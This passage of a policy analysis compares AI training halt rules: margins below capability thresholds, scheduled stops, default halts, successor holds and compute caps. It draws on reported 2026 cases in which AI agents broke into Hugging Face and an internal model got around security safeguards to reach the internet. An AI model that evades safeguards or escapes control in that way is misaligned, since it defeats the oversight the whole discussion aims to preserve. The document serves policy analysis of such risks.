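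The parallel with plutonium also fails in more basic ways. Plutonium does not become more dangerous in storage, and the time needed to convert it into weapon components depends on chemistry and engineering that change slowly. A model becomes more capable during ordinary, legal training, at a rate that has changed several times in a few years. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with the records, but no developer has a complete inventory of what a model can do. Once a model has a dangerous capability, there may be no further conversion step during which regulators could intervene.

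The IAEA has not settled how much speed matters, either. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) described a wide range of views on whether to detect diversions sooner or to make detection more sensitive. The choice between quick and thorough capability tests is similar. FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, reports that in practice the agency gives more weight to accounting for the quantity of material than to meeting the timeliness goals. It adds that missing a goal is not in itself evidence of diversion. A halt rule needs a similar distinction, because a model can meet the trigger without being dangerous.

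### The case against a wide margin

A wide margin stops some harmless models. Suppose the developer in the example has excellent elicitation, so there is no gap to cover. A model that meets the 51-hour trigger then has a real horizon of 51 hours. Training stops after the full 80-day lag, when the model's horizon is 80 hours. That is half the threshold, and the model would have needed another 122 days to become dangerous.

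Events at Anthropic in 2026 show how easily this could happen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. A halt rule set to trigger 5% below the threshold would have stopped these models in July, although both organisations considered their catastrophic risks low.

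The threshold itself may also be too low. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. If a similar ratio held at 50%, a benchmark horizon of 160 hours would correspond to only four or five hours of real research work. This gap is a good reason to doubt a threshold copied from a benchmark, but a weaker reason to narrow the margin below it. Hacking may also resemble the benchmark tasks more than research does, since an attacker can check whether an exploit works.

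Halts also delay benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", citing AI's promise for medicine, science and poverty reduction, and the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. But he wants the industry to slow down, and proposes laws with speed limits and mandatory testing. He objects to a general stop, not to one that depends on a model's abilities and safeguards. However, the wider the safety margin, the closer a conditional stop comes to a general one.

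A rule that often stops harmless models will also come under pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, but only while it believes the lead is significant.

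*Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy* reports that Anthropic has described a "zone of ambiguity" that kept its thresholds from working as clear signals for the whole industry. A wide margin could make that worse, because more models would fall between the trigger and the threshold, and their developers could argue about each one.

Perhaps the most awkward objection is that current models may already exceed the trigger. If horizons kept doubling every 129 days after Opus 4.6, the best model's would reach about 65 hours by the end of 2026, above the 51 hours in the example. A rule adopted now would then stop the leading developers immediately, or legislators would raise the trigger until it stopped nobody. METR's January task set couldn't show whether a model had reached 51 hours, because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

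### Steps before a full halt

One way to reduce the safety margin is to shorten the lag before debating where to set the trigger. With all four improvements in the earlier table, the trigger rises to 88 hours, which the trend would not reach until about February 2027. Developers who want a higher trigger would have a reason to test more often and report sooner.

The rest of the answer is to make a false alarm cheaper. Suppose that letting a dangerous model train on does 1,000 units of harm, wrongly halting a harmless one costs 100, and wrongly pausing it for two weeks costs 10. A halt is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 9%, but a pause is worthwhile at about 1%. The numbers are invented, but whenever a pause costs less than a halt, it makes sense on weaker evidence. A rule could therefore have several triggers:

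| Measured horizon | Response |
|---|---|
| 32 hours | The developer tests weekly and sends every result to the regulator |
| 51 hours | The developer pauses the run for two weeks while evaluators use their best elicitation, and restricts internal use |
| 88 hours | Training halts until the safeguards are adequate |

The full halt can wait until 88 hours because the earlier steps reduce the risk of waiting: weekly tests shorten the lag, and the two-week pause narrows the elicitation gap. If the doubling time fell to 61 days, the halt threshold would have to drop to 73 hours.

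Anthropic similarly says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. It has also taken such a step. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. However, pausing releases does not stop training.

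Under graded steps, a developer that dislikes the result of one test can ask for another and use the two-week pause to put off the halt. The rule should therefore state in advance what result allows training to resume, and keep the run stopped if the evaluators can't reach a conclusion in time.

### Skills without a smooth scale

Measuring the margin in doublings assumes that each doubling of task length adds about the same difficulty. Fithian found that a task's difficulty for AI rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people, except between 2 and 30 minutes. That offers some support for counting a margin between 51 and 160 hours in doublings, but there are few tasks that long to check it against.

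Many dangerous skills have no such scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability works like degrees Celsius, where each step is the same size. A benchmark can usually rank two models, but a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in ability or almost none. For some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, *General capability* notes that any success rate above zero would be transformative. Helping an amateur make a pathogen may be another such task. Half the threshold has no meaning in these cases, so the formula can't be used to set the trigger.

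A regulator can sometimes use a list of prerequisites instead. Suppose experts divide the work of making a pathogen into eight stages, and a model is dangerous once it can guide an amateur through all of them. If no model has ever gained more than two stages in 80 days, the regulator can set the trigger at six stages. A model that passed five at its last test could pass at most seven by the time training stopped. This method uses only the order of the results, so the stages don't have to be equally hard.

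The method still relies on past gains, which could be a poor guide to future ones. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its misalignment assessment that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale." The stages may also depend on one another, so a single improvement, such as learning to diagnose failed experiments, could let a model complete several more at once. If a model could go from completing five stages to eight between tests, the regulator would need to set the trigger at five or lower, and current models might already have reached it.

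## Which halt rules depend less on prompt detection?

A safety margin covers only the delay that the regulator has allowed for. If tests miss a capability for months, training continues past the threshold, however carefully the regulator chose the trigger. Some other halt rules are less vulnerable to late detection because their triggers are easier to observe than a capability.

| Design | What sets it off | Effect on the lag | Main cost |
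|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled stops | A set amount of training compute | The model doesn't train during tests, notice and decision | Longer runs |
| Default halt | Lack of convincing evidence of safety | Nobody has to find the capability first | Long stops and disputed evidence |
| Fixed hold | The end of a model's training | Some of the lag passes before the model helps build its successor | Slower research |
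| Forecast trigger | A prediction that a model will cross the threshold | Action can come before the capability | False alarms |
| Rival trigger | Another developer's model shows the capability | Developers don't wait for their own discovery | Halts for models that lack it |
| Compute limit | A set amount of compute, with no restart | Detection becomes unnecessary | The benefits of larger models |

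### Stops that don't wait for a discovery

With scheduled stops, a developer halts training after a set amount of compute and resumes only once the model has been tested. Developers already count operations, so an auditor could check from the logs that each stop happened on time. Testing, notice and the halt took up 50 days of the 80-day lag in the earlier example. If the model isn't training during those 50 days, the margin has to cover only the 30 days between tests, and the trigger could rise from 51 hours to about 67.

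Anthropic's first safety policy came close to this design, but relied on a buffer instead of stopping the run. Stopping is more expensive, since a three-week stop after every 30 days of training makes a run up to 70% longer. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, suggests that companies use spare compute to run existing models for paying customers, which could keep the chips in use during stops.

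Scheduled stops don't help if the tests are weak, because a model that passes them goes back into training. A default halt is stricter because training stays stopped unless the developer can show that continuing is safe. OpenAI argued for something similar in September, when it proposed structured safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning. Amodei wants companies to assess risks each time they start training a frontier model and the government to be able to block training that poses an unacceptable risk, according to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

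Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and the developer must bring that chance below 1%. If each negative test result divides the odds by nine, as in the earlier example, the developer needs three negative results, because two leave a 1.2% chance. The tests must be independent, so running the same method three times wouldn't be enough.

AI Futures Project's version would set a legal cap on the risk a company may pose. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from the company's operations over a coming period, and the weighted average of their estimates could not exceed the cap. The project's example cap is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which it admits is in one sense "enormously high". If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%.

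The organisation has since published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), which argues against relying on such assessments now. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Although this should in principle keep training stopped, Westover expects assessors to approve it anyway, because they would lack clear standards and be under heavy pressure to approve. The rule would also discourage developers from running tests in which a model might misbehave, such as hacking evaluations.

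OpenAI already uses a default halt on a small scale. Its new monitoring system automatically pauses a model's activity if staff can't resolve an alert within 30 minutes, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). That could reduce response lag to minutes. But it might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June wrongly concluded that the evaluation could continue.

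### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to limit recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the wait could grow over time.

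A hold of this kind gives people time to find a capability before the model contributes to the next training run, but it does not stop the run in which the capability appears. In the two best-documented incidents of 2026, OpenAI took 24 days to understand what its tests had produced, and Anthropic took at least 84. If delays of that length began on the last day of training, a 14-day hold would be too short for either, a 60-day hold would outlast OpenAI's, and a 90-day hold might outlast both.

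A hold would slow the overall pace of AI only modestly. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day hold, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day hold would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would arrive 126 days later with a 60-day hold and 37 days later with a 14-day one. The delay is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of figures come from AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

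Critics want a hold longer than the 14 days offered. AI Futures Project suggests nine months, and Westover suggests six months as a stopgap. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. He supposes that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, it will take six more generations of Claude to reach the capability level that concerns him. A 14-day hold on each would add 84 days in total.

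A nine-month hold would also probably lead companies to release models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give outsiders a chance to find dangerous abilities first. That helps when the danger is a model that corrupts its successor, but it helps little when the danger is misuse by the public.

### Forecasts and rivals' models as triggers

A halt rule triggered by a forecast could in principle make detection lag negative, because the regulator would act before the capability exists. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research already works partly this way, since the company's expectation can be enough to meet it. AI Futures Project's risk assessments are also forward-looking. To satisfy the assessors, a company might need a plan in case its next training run produces a more capable model than expected.

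The drawback is that a forecast of when models will reach a given time horizon could be about 155 days wrong in either direction, according to an earlier calculation. To guard against an error that large, a regulator would have to halt training 155 days before the predicted date, a margin longer than an entire 90-day run. Forecasts seem better suited to deciding when to test more often than to ordering a halt.

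A regulator can also treat one company's model as a warning about others. Once one model can exploit browsers without help, others trained with similar compute may soon be able to. The regulator could then lower the trigger for all comparable models, or require their developers to test them thoroughly within a week. Anthropic's behaviour in July suggests this would work. It began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found an incident that had gone unnoticed for about three months.

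This design can't help with the first model to acquire a capability. It also gives the leading company an incentive to announce a dangerous result, because doing so could slow its competitors. Requiring competitors to test for the capability, and halting them only if the result is positive or unclear, would weaken that incentive.

### Limits on compute

The most drastic design limits the computation used in training, so it doesn't need capability tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented at the 2026 IASEAI conference) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require authorities to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allow smaller runs without permission.

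The ban would apply to models far behind the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the EU's threshold for systemic risk is ten times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce dangerous abilities. They accept that the agreement, which might last for decades, would give up beneficial AI, impose costs on industry, end the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information.

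To enforce the agreement, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they would let developers build more capable models within the same limit on operations.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a milder limit on a company's whole research budget, under which companies could use at most 15% of their compute to improve capabilities. Companies would log every job, classify it by purpose and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year.

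A cap on research compute makes each day of detection lag less dangerous, though it doesn't shorten the lag. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company starts by using 64% of its compute for capabilities. If cutting that share to 15% slowed training proportionally, a 46-day overrun would produce about as much training as 11 days at the old pace. A company could avoid some of the slowdown by concentrating the remaining compute on its most important run.

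### One late discovery under three designs

Suppose a run needs 90 days of training at a constant rate of compute, and the model becomes able to carry out a complete network intrusion on day 40. Routine tests miss this. A new scaffold reveals it on day 110, which is 20 days after training ends.

| Rule | Overrun | Situation on day 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary halt rule | 50 days | There is no run left to halt |
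| Stops after 30 and 60 days of training, if tests at the second stop succeed | 20 days | The developer has known since the second stop |
| The same stops, if the tests fail | 50 days | As under the ordinary rule |
| 14-day hold | 50 days | Researchers have been free to use the model for 6 days |
| 60-day hold | 50 days | 40 days of the hold remain |
| Compute limit reached after 30 days | None | The model never gained the ability |
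| Compute limit reached after 60 days | 20 days | Training ended long ago |

If each scheduled stop lasts two weeks and its tests have an 80% chance of revealing the ability, the average overrun is 26 days. The two stops make the run 31% longer. A developer could cut the overrun further by stopping more often, but only if the tests are good enough.

The compute limit gives the same result whether the tests are good or bad, as long as the regulator has set it low enough. The regulator also needs to lower it as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient, a later model would need only about 13 days' worth of compute to gain the ability. A limit set at 30 days' worth would then let training continue for about 17 days' worth after that point.

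### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic's decision in February to drop its 2023 pause pledge shows a weakness of rules that depend on a developer's own findings. No particular capability prompted the change. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic had hoped such commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but none had followed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the policy, said the old commitments had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. A company also has less incentive to look for dangers if finding one would force it to stop. Scheduled stops and compute limits largely avoid these problems, because a low test score doesn't postpone them.

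In June, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, officials had been able to preview the model, and a source said they stepped in because it had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials detected the capability early in this case, and they already knew what to worry about from a rival's model. But their request did not restrict training, only the release.

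The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about a new model, Astra, caused OpenAI's August slowdown. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It paused some internal work on the model and delayed its wider release. On 18 August it announced a broader pause, which stopped some training for two weeks.

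| Slowdown | What was known | How soon action followed | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 release limit, June | Officials had previewed its abilities | Before release | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped for a "couple of weeks" | The government wanted its agencies to test and approve the model |
| OpenAI training pause, August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Announced 28 days after OpenAI disclosed its role | Two weeks | OpenAI had added monitoring |
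| Astra delay, August | OpenAI couldn't rule out critical hacking ability | Unknown | 27 days from the announcement | Phased release on 3 September |
| Anthropic training pause, summer | Two incidents reported in late July | Within weeks | Several weeks | Anthropic had tightened its controls |

The Astra case is the most useful for designing a halt rule, because OpenAI acted on a doubt instead of waiting for proof. The doubt was justified, since the released model was OpenAI's first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026). OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model anyway. Acting promptly gained less than four weeks, and OpenAI alone decided that this was enough.

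Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that, days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. By 2 September, Anthropic had disclosed a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models.

In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. It also pulled a planned release of GPT-6.1, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks and moved more staff to safety work. Lifland's median estimate is that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low.

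Investors did not punish Anthropic for the November delay, and its shares rose about 7% at the market's opening (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). But a six-week delay that leaves research running costs a company little, so this reaction is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a long halt.

These decisions had no public schedule and no agreed test for resuming. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than only ad hoc decisions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues instead that pacing means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. Toner's approach wastes less time when a model is safe, but it depends on being able to test whether the model meets the standard. With today's tests, a minimum delay is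 a sensible precaution even if it is sometimes too long.

### Rivals, verification and regulatory capture

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published in the summer, acknowledges that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing down by itself. More than 1,200 signed it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among them. The signatories wanted the US government to back international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

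Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded to the Astra delay by saying that one company's temporary pause was not enough and that governments should immediately stop the creation of superhuman autonomous systems (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*). Amodei (2026), by contrast, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means in practice, which lets opponents attack proposals that supporters never made. His complaint is fair, since the term is used for both a 14-day hold and a complete ban on large runs.

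How much a country can slow down depends on its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. AI Futures Project puts the current lead at four to eight months but thinks catching up would take about a year, because much Chinese progress relies on American models and algorithms. On either estimate, the United States would stay ahead after a few two-week stops or a 60-day hold, provided the delays didn't accumulate over many generations of models. It would lose its lead during a long ban, which is why Scher and colleagues insist that such a ban cover every country.

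Rules that count compute are the easiest to verify. An auditor can compare a company's logs with the number of chips it owns and ask what any unlogged chips were doing. A fixed hold is harder to verify because someone must judge whether a model is helping with capabilities research, safety research or ordinary programming. A default halt is harder still, since two competent assessors could read the same evidence and disagree. AI Futures Project warns that this room for disagreement also lets a hostile government punish a company it dislikes.

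The charge of regulatory capture is that leading companies promote safety rules to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to do this. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to this accusation. The company has a commercial interest in the rules it proposes, but that doesn't show they are wrong, and the charge applies more to some rule designs than to others.

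A default halt could favour large companies, which can afford specialists to write and defend safety documents. A fixed hold falls mainly on the companies with the most capable models, so it would burden Anthropic more than a start-up. Compute limits would spare small developers but could also protect today's leaders. If a government banned large new training runs but let companies keep selling their existing models, no newcomer could train a competitor.
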